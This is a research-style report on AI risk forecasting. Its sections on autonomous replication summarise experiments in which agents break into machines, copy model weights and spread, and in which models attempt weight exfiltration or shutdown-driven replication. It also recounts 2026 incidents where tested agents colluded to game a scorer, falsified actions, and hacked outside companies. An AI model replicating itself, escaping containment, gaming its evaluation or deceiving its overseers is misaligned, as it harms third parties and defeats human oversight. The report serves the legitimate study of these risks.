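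Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether a model can predict what its own forecasts will depend on. They had models forecast the same event many times, then compared the explanations in pairs to find facts on which the two forecasts differed, which they called discovered cruxes. Separately, they asked a model to predict the cruxes without seeing any of the forecasts. The forecasts covered 59 college basketball games and 15 Metaculus questions.

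The researchers took 25 cruxes from each list, grouped those that meant the same thing, and counted the groups that contained cruxes from both lists. For the basketball games, 13.4% of groups contained both. When the researchers kept the groups but shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from, 39.2% did. For the Metaculus questions, the figures were 39.9% before shuffling and 70.9% after. The predicted and discovered cruxes matched less often than they would by chance. Taking the cruxes from a single forecast worked better but still missed many.

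For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive. A discovered crux was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The second is much more specific, and such differences explain some of the gap. When Reber and colleagues asked for more specific predictions, the gap for the basketball games fell from 24.7 to 16.4 percentage points. They also counted every crux equally, so the facts the models missed may mostly be ones that would hardly have changed a forecast. The turnover question is about a past game, so someone could look up the answer, and a discovered crux like this may show only that one forecast overlooked something.

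### Whether these results apply to 2100

Neither study tested anything as remote as extinction by 2100, and the CruxBench score would not work for it. The benchmark left out questions whose price stayed within ten points of 0% or 100% throughout the window, and the skeptics' estimates of extinction fall in that range. For someone at 0.1%, even learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction would yield only 0.011 bits on average, less than Claude Opus 4.6 scored with an ordinary question. Dividing by that maximum would solve the scale problem, but there would still be no useful market price, because few people would tie up money until 2100 and nobody could collect on a correct bet on extinction.

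A panel of forecasters could replace the market. Language models would write hundreds of questions, and people would give conditional forecasts on the best ones, as they did for the trees. McCaslin and colleagues suggest using language models in this way to reduce the cost. But the panel would show only how far people expect to change their minds, whereas CruxBench measures how far a market actually moved. The finding that models write only slightly better questions than chance comes from a task in which timing within a month matters a great deal. It may not apply to cruxes for 2100, which don't need such precise timing.

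The method that Reber and colleagues used is easier to transfer, because it works before the outcome is known. Anyone could have a model forecast extinction a hundred times and compare the explanations. This would reveal the model's cruxes, which may differ from those of the skeptics or the concerned group. It would also miss some of the deepest disagreements, such as whether the arrival of advanced AI resembles the arrival of humans among other large mammals, because the instructions restrict the cruxes to yes-or-no questions about verifiable facts.

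Conditional forecasts depend on people knowing in advance what would change their minds. The models in this study were poor at a similar task, which raises doubt about whether human forecasters can do it. People may be better than the models, but there is little evidence either way so far. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking, once the 2030 questions begin to resolve, whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would.

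## What has been found about autonomous replication since 2023

By mid-October 2026, AI systems had copied themselves from one computer to another in laboratory tests, and AI agents under evaluation had broken into real companies' computer systems. Nobody had reported a system that copied itself, found its own resources and kept running when people wanted to switch it off. The replication question resolves "yes" only if METR or a similar body concludes that AI can do roughly that. Researchers have measured copying much more thoroughly than finding resources or avoiding shutdown, and have seen it improve quickly.

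### Copying

In 2023, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at ARC Evals, the group that became METR, published an early set of tests for "autonomous replication and adaptation", their name for a system's abilities to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new problems in the wild. They built four simple agents, each a language model connected to tools, and tested how far the agents could get. They wrote that once a system has these abilities, it may become much harder to limit what else it can do.

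The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that AI models' success rate on its replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The institute's benchmark RepliBench (2025) divides replication into 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing the model on a new computer, and staying there. On 15 of the 20 families, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

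RepliBench's standard of at least one success in ten tries is generous, because a model that succeeds 7% of the time will usually meet it if the tries are independent. RepliBench also scored each task separately and did not test whether a model could carry out the whole sequence. A model could therefore score well on the separate tasks and still nearly always fail the full sequence. For example, a model that manages each of five steps 60% of the time will get through all five less than 8% of the time, if its failures are independent.

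Researchers at Fudan University tested the copying step in 2025. According to Air and colleagues, the Fudan team gave an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model, direct access to the target computer, and the agent produced a working copy in 70% of trials. This showed that a freely available model could install itself on another machine, but not that the agent could have got into that machine, paid for it or kept control of it.

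*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, counts the Fudan experiment as weak evidence for autonomous replication and RepliBench as weak evidence against it, because the models in RepliBench fell short of what full replication would need. The RepliBench results can look encouraging when compared with the whole task, but alarming when compared with what models could do two years earlier.

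### Breaking in and copying in one run

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested the two halves together in May 2026. They instructed an agent to break into a second computer, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the model there. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. The agent knew the target's address but had to find the weakness and choose how to install the model.

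The table shows the results for the first target. It leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Weights it copied | Attempts | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 85 | 0 |
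| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | its own | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 48 | 16 (33%) |

The most widely quoted figure, the rise from 6% to 81%, does not strictly measure self-replication. Claude and GPT models run on their companies' servers and have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. A chain of replications that began with Claude Opus 4.6 would therefore have continued with a weaker model, whose success rate was 19%. The Qwen models did copy themselves, which was possible because anyone can download their weights.

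The rise also came mostly from what the models did after breaking in. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 attempts, but copied the weights in only eight and got the model to answer in two. Opus 4.6 took control slightly less often, but usually went on to copy the weights and get the model to answer. Within a year, models had become better at moving a very large file and getting unfamiliar software to run, which is ordinary computer administration. They are likely to keep improving at this, since their developers want them to do it for paying customers.

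Success rates are lower when refusals are counted. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and produced a working copy in only 15% of all its runs. Leaving refusals out makes sense when measuring what AI can do, particularly with open-weight models, whose safety training users can remove. But a refusal also stops a chain of copies. At the third jump in a chain, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 327 of 421 runs and succeeded in six.

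Each successful copy could attack another machine. In one demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a computer in Canada. Without further help, it copied itself to computers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it. This is the closest published result to the first part of the replication question, though the researchers had rented all four computers and made three of them easy to break into.

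Such a chain would grow if each copy made, on average, more than one further copy before somebody removed it, and would die out if the average were below one. At a success rate of 33%, a copy needs about three reachable targets to replace itself. At 6%, the larger Qwen model's rate on its third jump, it needs about 16, or about 70 if refusals are counted. These figures don't measure how often a copy would find a suitable target outside the laboratory.

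Palisade also built a public simulator that assumes an unlimited supply of targets as weak as those in the test. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours in this simulator. That means the number doubled about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this result an upper limit. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compared the experiment's test environments to "soft jelly". He thought the results would look far less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring.

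Air and colleagues concede most of this. Each of their targets had one easy flaw and no defences, and stored login details where real applications seldom do. They reply that other research shows AI getting better at breaking into harder systems, and that their contribution is to study what happens after the break-in. That is a fair defence of their findings on copying, but an assessment of replication "in the wild" also has to consider whether AI can break in.

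### Copying to household devices

Most computers can't run a model like Qwen3.6-27B, which limits where it could spread. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (October 2026) asked whether cheap household devices could be used instead. They work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models.

*Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a test in which researchers split replication into four stages: finding devices on a network, getting into them, installing the software to run a model, and spreading further. The researchers left out the second stage because, they said, earlier work had already shown that small models could do it. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, completed the other three stages on all eight test machines in four out of five runs.

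GLM-5.2 is larger than the models that Zhou and Freeman have in mind for such devices. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer (parameters are the individual numbers in the weights) could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. One with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The hardware included Mac computers and the RTX 4090, a powerful graphics card, according to TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says*, so not all eight successes were on the kind of hardware found in a smart oven.

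In another test, each copy left notes for its successors on what had worked and what had failed. iXBT reports that Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, succeeded in 45% of attempts in the first generation and 84% in later ones, though its weights did not change. If this carries over to real networks, defenders would learn less about the next generation from one generation's failures than they do with ordinary malware, which follows fixed code.

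Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2's results on the simplified test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. To replicate autonomously, such a model would still have to break into devices, avoid removal and do everything in one run, with far less computing power than the researchers had.

### Acquiring resources

An AI system that spreads needs computing power, which it could steal, or rent with money it has earned or stolen. Palisade's agents took over computers with suitable chips, so on a generous reading they acquired a resource, but the researchers had set up those computers as targets. Few publicly accessible servers have suitable chips. Air and colleagues think that finding ones an agent could also break into is probably the main obstacle to replication in the wild, though they didn't test this.

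Household devices are easy to find but weak. Anthropic's team connected 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and used them to run a single model with 25 billion parameters. Kimwolf, a real network of hijacked devices, infected more than 2 million machines, yet iXBT puts their combined computing power at about that of 40 specialised AI chips. If those chips are comparable to the ones Palisade rented for its larger Qwen model, at $5 to $8 an hour for two, renting the same computing power as the whole network would cost roughly $100 to $160 an hour. A replicator on such devices might survive for a long time without gaining the means to do much.

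There is even less evidence about whether AI agents could support themselves financially. According to TechRadar, Anthropic's researchers describe an AI worm (a program that spreads by itself) that sells its services on a freelancing site, and another that steals login details for commercial AI services and so doesn't need to carry its own weights. Both are scenarios, not experimental results. The closest thing to a real case is an experimental agent that mined cryptocurrency without permission. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that scientists linked to Alibaba described it in December 2025. Mining turns someone else's computing power into money, but to support itself, an agent would also have to keep control of the coins and spend them on computers that its developers couldn't switch off.

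RepliBench includes tasks on obtaining resources, but no test has had an agent start with nothing, cover its costs for some weeks and pass the same ability on to a copy. Such a test would be awkward to run because the cheapest ways to get money and computers quickly are illegal.

### Avoiding shutdown

Some experiments test whether models copy themselves when they might be shut down. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Air and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which an automated process periodically shuts down part of the service that an agent must maintain, and the agent can respond by copying itself to other machines. The paper cites an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues (2025), who gave models access to a computer cluster and found that more than half of the models tried to replicate under this kind of operational pressure.

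In these experiments, copying itself helps the agent do its job. The agent faces a simple program rather than a security team, so success would be weak evidence that it could outlast people who were looking for it. The experiments are better evidence of whether agents are inclined to replicate than of whether they can, and the replication question is about ability.

Evidence on whether models are inclined to replicate is mixed. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to send its weights elsewhere in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. The UK AI Security Institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously in its evaluations, even as the models' scores rose.

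METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) examines how hard it would be to get rid of rogue AI agents once they had multiplied, and treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat. If such agents ran in hidden clusters of computers, authorities would probably find it impractical to shut them down, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a machine-written summary. On this view, an AI system may not need exceptional cunning to survive, largely because its many copies would be spread across many places and legal systems.

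That argument starts from a population that is already large and well hidden, and reaching that point is the difficult part. O'Reilly points out that an agent of the kind Palisade tested would have to move about 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every machine it took over. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI, and that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. Both points can be right, because a company that never handles AI models ought to notice a transfer of that size but is also unlikely to own the chips the agent needs.

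Experience with ordinary malware suggests that removal efforts eliminate most infections but not all. Cleanup of Mirai, an earlier network of hijacked devices, removed 92% of it within 14 days, according to iXBT. A population cut to 8% of its size needs fewer than four doublings to recover, and Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to double within days. Whether the replicator recovered would depend on how many cleaned devices were still vulnerable.

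### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

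The agents were taking a test of hacking skills, and many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They worked together to find a way to fool the automated scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to get clues about how the scorer worked. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined in anyway.

OpenAI launched the 1,200 agents itself, and the number on the board grew as it launched more on 10 and 11 July, not because the agents copied themselves. The incident is relevant to whether agents can acquire resources. The agents used working login details that one of them had found on the internet, and ran programs on a cloud computer that another company's customer was renting. They used these to cheat on a test, and METR's account contains no sign that they wanted a place to run themselves outside OpenAI's control.

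The incident gives mixed evidence on whether agents will try to avoid shutdown. Roughly 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified actions, all of them small trials, and at least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in altering their records. In the cases METR saw, the deception was aimed at the scorer, not at the humans who could switch the agents off. Some agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own runs because the results would help the others. When a large share of the runs ended early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators, the attack slowed. Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day.

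A system determined to survive would hardly behave this way. But the board kept the group's knowledge after individual agents stopped, and new agents resumed the work within hours. A group can persist this way without any agent copying its weights, as long as somebody keeps launching new agents. Such a group is less independent than the replicator in the question but harder to stop than a single agent.

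METR lists important limits to its review. The review covered events only up to 13 July, although agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that. It relied heavily on AI tools, which often made mistakes, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. It did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, so it doesn't show what they would have done if their survival had been at stake.

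Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models reached the open internet and compromised three real organisations during tests that were meant to be sealed off. One model uploaded malware that ran on 15 systems before it was removed. Anthropic called this a failure of containment. The malware was not a copy of Claude, so the case shows that a model's actions can spread beyond a test, but it does not show that a model can copy itself to outside systems.

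Anthropic found the first three of these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent. The agent missed a further set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January, and the company then widened its search to about 481 million. Developers can therefore overlook unsanctioned actions on their own systems for months, so the lack of any known case of sustained replication is weaker evidence that none has occurred than it would be if they were watching closely. Still, a population of copies that spread and spent money would also leave traces on other people's machines.

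In February and March 2026, before any of this became public, METR looked for a similar danger in the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. The motive could be mundane, since companies reward models for solving problems, and more computing power helps. An agent that started extra copies of itself on its developer's machines would meet part of the standard for autonomous replication, but it would still depend on a company that could turn the machines off.

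### How the question would resolve today

One could argue for "yes" because the question concerns what AI can do, and there is some evidence for each part of it. An open-weight model, given one instruction, copied itself across three continents using computers it broke into. In the Hugging Face case, other agents got into a real company's systems, which answers much of the objection about soft targets. METR itself has found small rogue deployments plausible and has argued that a dispersed population would be very hard to remove.

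But these results come from different systems. The model that copied itself did so against weak targets that the researchers had set up. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers, and to replicate they would have had to steal their own weights and find hardware powerful enough to run them. The argument that removal is impractical applies to a population that doesn't exist yet. A system that combined the best result from each case could probably replicate in the wild, but nobody has tested one.

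"No" is therefore the better answer for now. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* calls the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" and finds a substantial gap between doing the component tasks and replicating under realistic constraints. That assessment relies on two studies from 2025, so it is probably slightly out of date. But Anthropic, which has newer results and has been warning about the risk, also says that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" exists today, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic's experiments also did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres.

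Several people expect this to change soon. METR expected "the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially in the coming months", as quoted by Vermes in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a swarm of replicators able to take over much of the internet could be ready within 6 to 12 months. Neither statement gives a probability for autonomous replication itself. At least one earlier scenario set the date too early. The "Rogue Replication Timeline", an outside writer's variation on a 2025 scenario called *AI 2027*, had self-replicating AI systems spreading without human oversight from the middle of 2026.

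A "yes" also requires a qualified body to reach a conclusion, and the bodies best placed to do so have become less interested in this threshold. PulseAugur reports that METR has given a specific test for rogue replication lower priority than tests of general autonomy. Air and colleagues report that OpenAI moved replication to a research category in its safety framework, where it no longer affects whether a model can be released. They also report that Anthropic has dropped replication from the thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. AI could therefore become able to replicate in the wild before 2030 without any of these bodies formally announcing it, unless the first clear demonstration happens outside a laboratory.

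## Whether short-run results show which side is right

Superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated how fast AI would advance after 2022, and superforecasters did so by more, which is some evidence for the worried side. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all resolved tournament questions, and good short-run forecasters were no more or less worried about the long run than poor ones.

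### What the 2022 forecasts got right and wrong

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. These covered AI, biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a summary of its accuracy report, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred. Three are scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long passages).

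| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, was the biggest surprise. The superforecasters expected an AI to win gold in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, about three years after the forecasts were made.

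By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

The experts were thus more accurate than the superforecasters on AI and less accurate on green technology. The tournament recruited different experts for each subject, but both groups expected more change than the superforecasters did. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, and progress in AI happened to be rapid.

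Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is equivalent to the 3rd percentile.

Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

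The institute also compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their beliefs about long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A strong relationship is therefore unlikely, but 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly, so a modest one could easily have gone undetected.

### How much the AI surprises count

One way to weigh a surprising result is to compare the probabilities two groups gave it beforehand. The experts gave the olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and for the three test scores the ratios ranged from 2.2 to 3.5. If the four results were independent, one could multiply these ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1.

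The four results were far from independent, because they all depended on the same general progress in language models. Someone who underestimated that progress would probably get all four wrong. If the four are counted as one result, the evidence favours the experts by only about 3 to 1. The true figure is presumably between that and the figure for four independent results, and probably nearer 3 to 1.

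One mistake about the resources going into AI could skew many forecasts. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with estimates from the research organisation Epoch. Epoch estimated that spending on the largest training runs would grow by 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters expected 6% to 11% and the experts 6% to 20%. At the top of each range, spending would grow about 13-fold in four years by Epoch's estimate, twofold by the experts' and 1.5-fold by the superforecasters'. Anyone who expected such slow growth would also tend to expect slower progress on every test. Epoch's figures are estimates too, so they don't prove that the forecasters were wrong about spending.

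The tournament also tested only one side of the 2023 study, because the researchers drew the skeptics from the tournament but recruited the concerned group separately. The tournament's AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction, far below the 25% chance of existential catastrophe that the median concerned participant started with. The experts' better forecasts of AI progress are therefore only indirect evidence that the concerned group is right.

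### How the 2030 questions stand

The two groups in the 2023 study disagreed about what would happen by 2030. The table shows each group's median forecasts on six of the study's questions, as reported by Rosenberg and colleagues.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | Arguable |
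| AI forecasts better than ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | Close |
| The US government requires testing before deployment | 80% | 10% | Testing is voluntary |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% | Unsettled |
| AI writes better AI software and deploys it, both unasked | 10% | 2% | No known case |
| The computing needed for top performance falls 100-fold in a month | 15% | 2% | No known case |

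The question about disabling an AI lists several kinds of power-seeking behaviour, including hacking on the system's own initiative. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 appear to meet that condition, since many of them recognised that the attack was outside their task. It is less clear whether OpenAI tried to disable the system, because stopping a group of agents leaves the underlying model intact and the company can start it again.

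The answer to the forecasting question is "yes" if an AI beats the median forecast of ten superforecasters on 100 questions. Half of these would be about things with long data series, such as the price of oil, and half about things without them, such as a close mayoral election in a small town. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that an AI model reached parity with superforecasters in July 2026 on the institute's benchmark, ForecastBench. Parity isn't quite enough for a "yes", but AI has more than three years left to surpass the superforecasters.

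*The copier line* reports that 437 of 527 entries on this benchmark scored significantly worse than the market prices they had been shown. An AI can therefore match superforecasters and still do worse than it would by copying the market.

Mandatory testing looks much less likely than the concerned group expected. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that made evaluation of the most advanced models voluntary, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would require developers of those models to hire independent auditors, but House Democrats signalled strong opposition and Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical. Even if it passes, people could dispute whether regular audits count as testing before deployment.

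The mathematics question requires a solution to the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems that David Hilbert listed in 1900, or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. A panel must also agree that prompts to an AI system produced the key pieces of the solution. An AI company's announcement would not settle the question by itself, because mathematicians would first have to check the proof. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That forecast has an easier condition and a later deadline than the mathematics question.

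The skeptics gave the higher probability here, so a "yes" would count in their favour. They did not always expect less from AI than the concerned group did. Both groups also thought that AI would probably be able to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code reliably, with medians of 70% for the skeptics and 65% for the concerned group. Because these forecasts are so close, either outcome will do little to show which group is right.

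Anthropic warned in June 2026 that AI might soon be able to improve itself, but an AI that improves itself at its developers' request would not meet the condition on AI writing AI.

The efficiency question is about whether better methods will cut the computing needed for a given result 100-fold in a month. At the fastest rate in Epoch's estimates, that would take about three years, so progress would have to be about 37 times faster.

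If these questions end as they now stand, with AI winning the forecasting contest and the mathematics question left out, which side is ahead depends on one ambiguous question, about disabling an AI. If the attack on Hugging Face leads to a "yes" on that question, the concerned group's medians will have given this set of answers about 1.8 times the probability that the skeptics' medians did. If it doesn't, the skeptics' medians will have given the set about 4.4 times the probability that the concerned group's did. This treats the questions as independent, which they aren't, but it shows how little the results so far favour either side.

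### Whether anyone has changed their estimate

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the ninth survey, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people, as well as smaller AI disasters, cybercrime, democratic backsliding and when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model.

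The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in May and June 2026, the experts gave AI a 0.3% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any source at 10% by 2100, so AI accounted for about half the risk they saw.

The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe of about this size by 2100. The 2026 figure was 5%, but the institute asked different people a slightly different question, so the drop doesn't show that experts have become less worried. Still, if four years of surprisingly fast progress had greatly alarmed experts in general, the 2026 figure would probably be higher.

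In the other survey, 272 experts rated 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to prove catastrophic, and five stayed above 10% even with reasonable precautions. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) gives that survey's threshold for catastrophe as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. This is much lower than a threshold of a tenth of humanity, which is more than 800 million people, so the two surveys don't contradict each other.

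Panel members have revised their views about the size of AI's impact, mostly by small amounts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the first and eighth surveys, in which members rated AI against past technologies. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". Across all participants, 74% stayed within one point of their original forecast, 15% raised it by more than that and 11% lowered it by more.

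Superforecasters have therefore moved towards the worried side on how much AI will matter. That doesn't necessarily mean they think catastrophe is more likely, since a very important technology could also be very good for people. AI researchers' median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment doubled between the 2023 and 2024 AI Impacts surveys, but their mean estimate rose by only two percentage points.

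The most direct test would be to ask the 22 participants in the 2023 study again. Their conditional forecasts are an imperfect substitute. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that the concerned participants often didn't expect new policies to change their estimates much, yet several had just lowered theirs because governments were paying more attention to AI. Similarly, the lack of compulsory testing in 2026 might have made them more worried again, although the median participant had said the testing question wouldn't matter.

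### Why faster progress need not raise the estimate

An estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe combines a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive with a forecast of what will happen once it does. Test scores and olympiad medals are mainly evidence about when it will arrive. Someone who becomes sure that powerful AI is coming may still expect people to control it.

Rosenberg and colleagues report that the skeptics already gave powerful AI a median 90% chance of arriving by 2100. Suppose a skeptic at that median gives a 0.13% chance of catastrophe if powerful AI arrives and none if it doesn't. The overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.13%, or about 0.12%. If fast progress makes the arrival certain, the estimate rises only to 0.13%.

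When powerful AI arrives could matter more than this suggests. If it arrives in 2035 rather than 2080, a catastrophe has 65 years to happen before 2100 instead of 20. Assuming the same small risk in every year after arrival, the earlier date would raise this skeptic's estimate from 0.13% to about 0.42%. An early arrival might also leave less time to prepare, which would raise the risk in each year.

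Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction by 2100 when they supposed that artificial general intelligence or a similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Four times their median of 0.38% is about 1.5%, half of the experts' 3%. Disagreement about timing can therefore explain part of the gap, but a large part would remain even if the two groups agreed on when such AI would arrive.

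AI models' forecasts of these risks also depend only moderately on the speed of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading models for the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030, and their median estimate was 0.47%. It then asked each model to suppose that within six months AI would reach a level of ability that the model had given only a one-in-four chance. This raised the estimate by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.7%. The models' estimates for 2050 range from 1.5% to 7.5%, and nobody can check such forecasts yet.

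Evidence of progress can even make worried people less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the concerned group's median estimate would be 20% if AI solved one of the famous mathematics problems and 23.75% if it didn't. Some participants may have thought that a system that does brilliant mathematics without causing harm would be reassuring.

Evidence about how AI systems behave bears more directly on what powerful AI would do. In February 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said of early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of being tested that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The skeptics had asked for real examples of this kind, but the relevant 2030 question is stricter. It requires a leading model to show that it can deceive human experts over a sustained period. The skeptics gave that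 a 5% chance, and their median estimate of catastrophe would be 0.22% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't.

### Whether repeated errors should reduce trust

The worried side can reply that superforecasters often start from how fast the world has usually changed. If this made them underestimate AI four times in a row, it may have distorted their estimates of catastrophe as well as of timing. Two of the skeptics' main arguments, that 2100 is too soon and that people will manage to control AI, depend on change being slow enough for people to keep up. On this view, anyone who relied on the superforecasters' judgement in 2022 should now rely on it less.

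This argument is sound, but it supports only a limited change. Someone who trusted the tournament's two groups equally in 2022 would have averaged their estimates of the chance of extinction, 3% from the experts and 0.38% from the superforecasters, to get 1.7%. If the AI results count 3 to 1 in the experts' favour, and short-run accuracy carries over fully to the long run, the experts now deserve three-quarters of the weight and the average rises to 2.3%. At 65 to 1, it would be just under 3%. Shifting trust to these experts can't raise the estimate above their own 3%, however badly the superforecasters did.

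Short-run accuracy also doesn't fully carry over to long-run forecasts. The experts underestimated AI in all four cases too, though by less, and the correlation between accuracy and belief in long-term risk was close to zero. Expecting things to continue as before worked well across the tournament as a whole, and forecasters who abandoned that habit because it failed on AI would have done worse on green technology.

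The time spans also differ greatly. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a forecasting project in which the average question stayed open for 214 days, while the tournament's forecasts for 2100 looked ahead more than 130 times as far. There is some evidence that experts can beat simple historical averages on certain questions over 25 years, although they are much less accurate at that range than over two years. Nobody has shown that anyone can forecast technological change well over many decades.

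The skeptics can't claim much credit for the absence of an AI catastrophe so far, because almost everyone expected none by now. For example, a tournament question that resolves in 2030 asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the outcome only 1.09 times the probability that the experts did (99% versus 91%). It would take 26 such non-events to offset one such affirmation.

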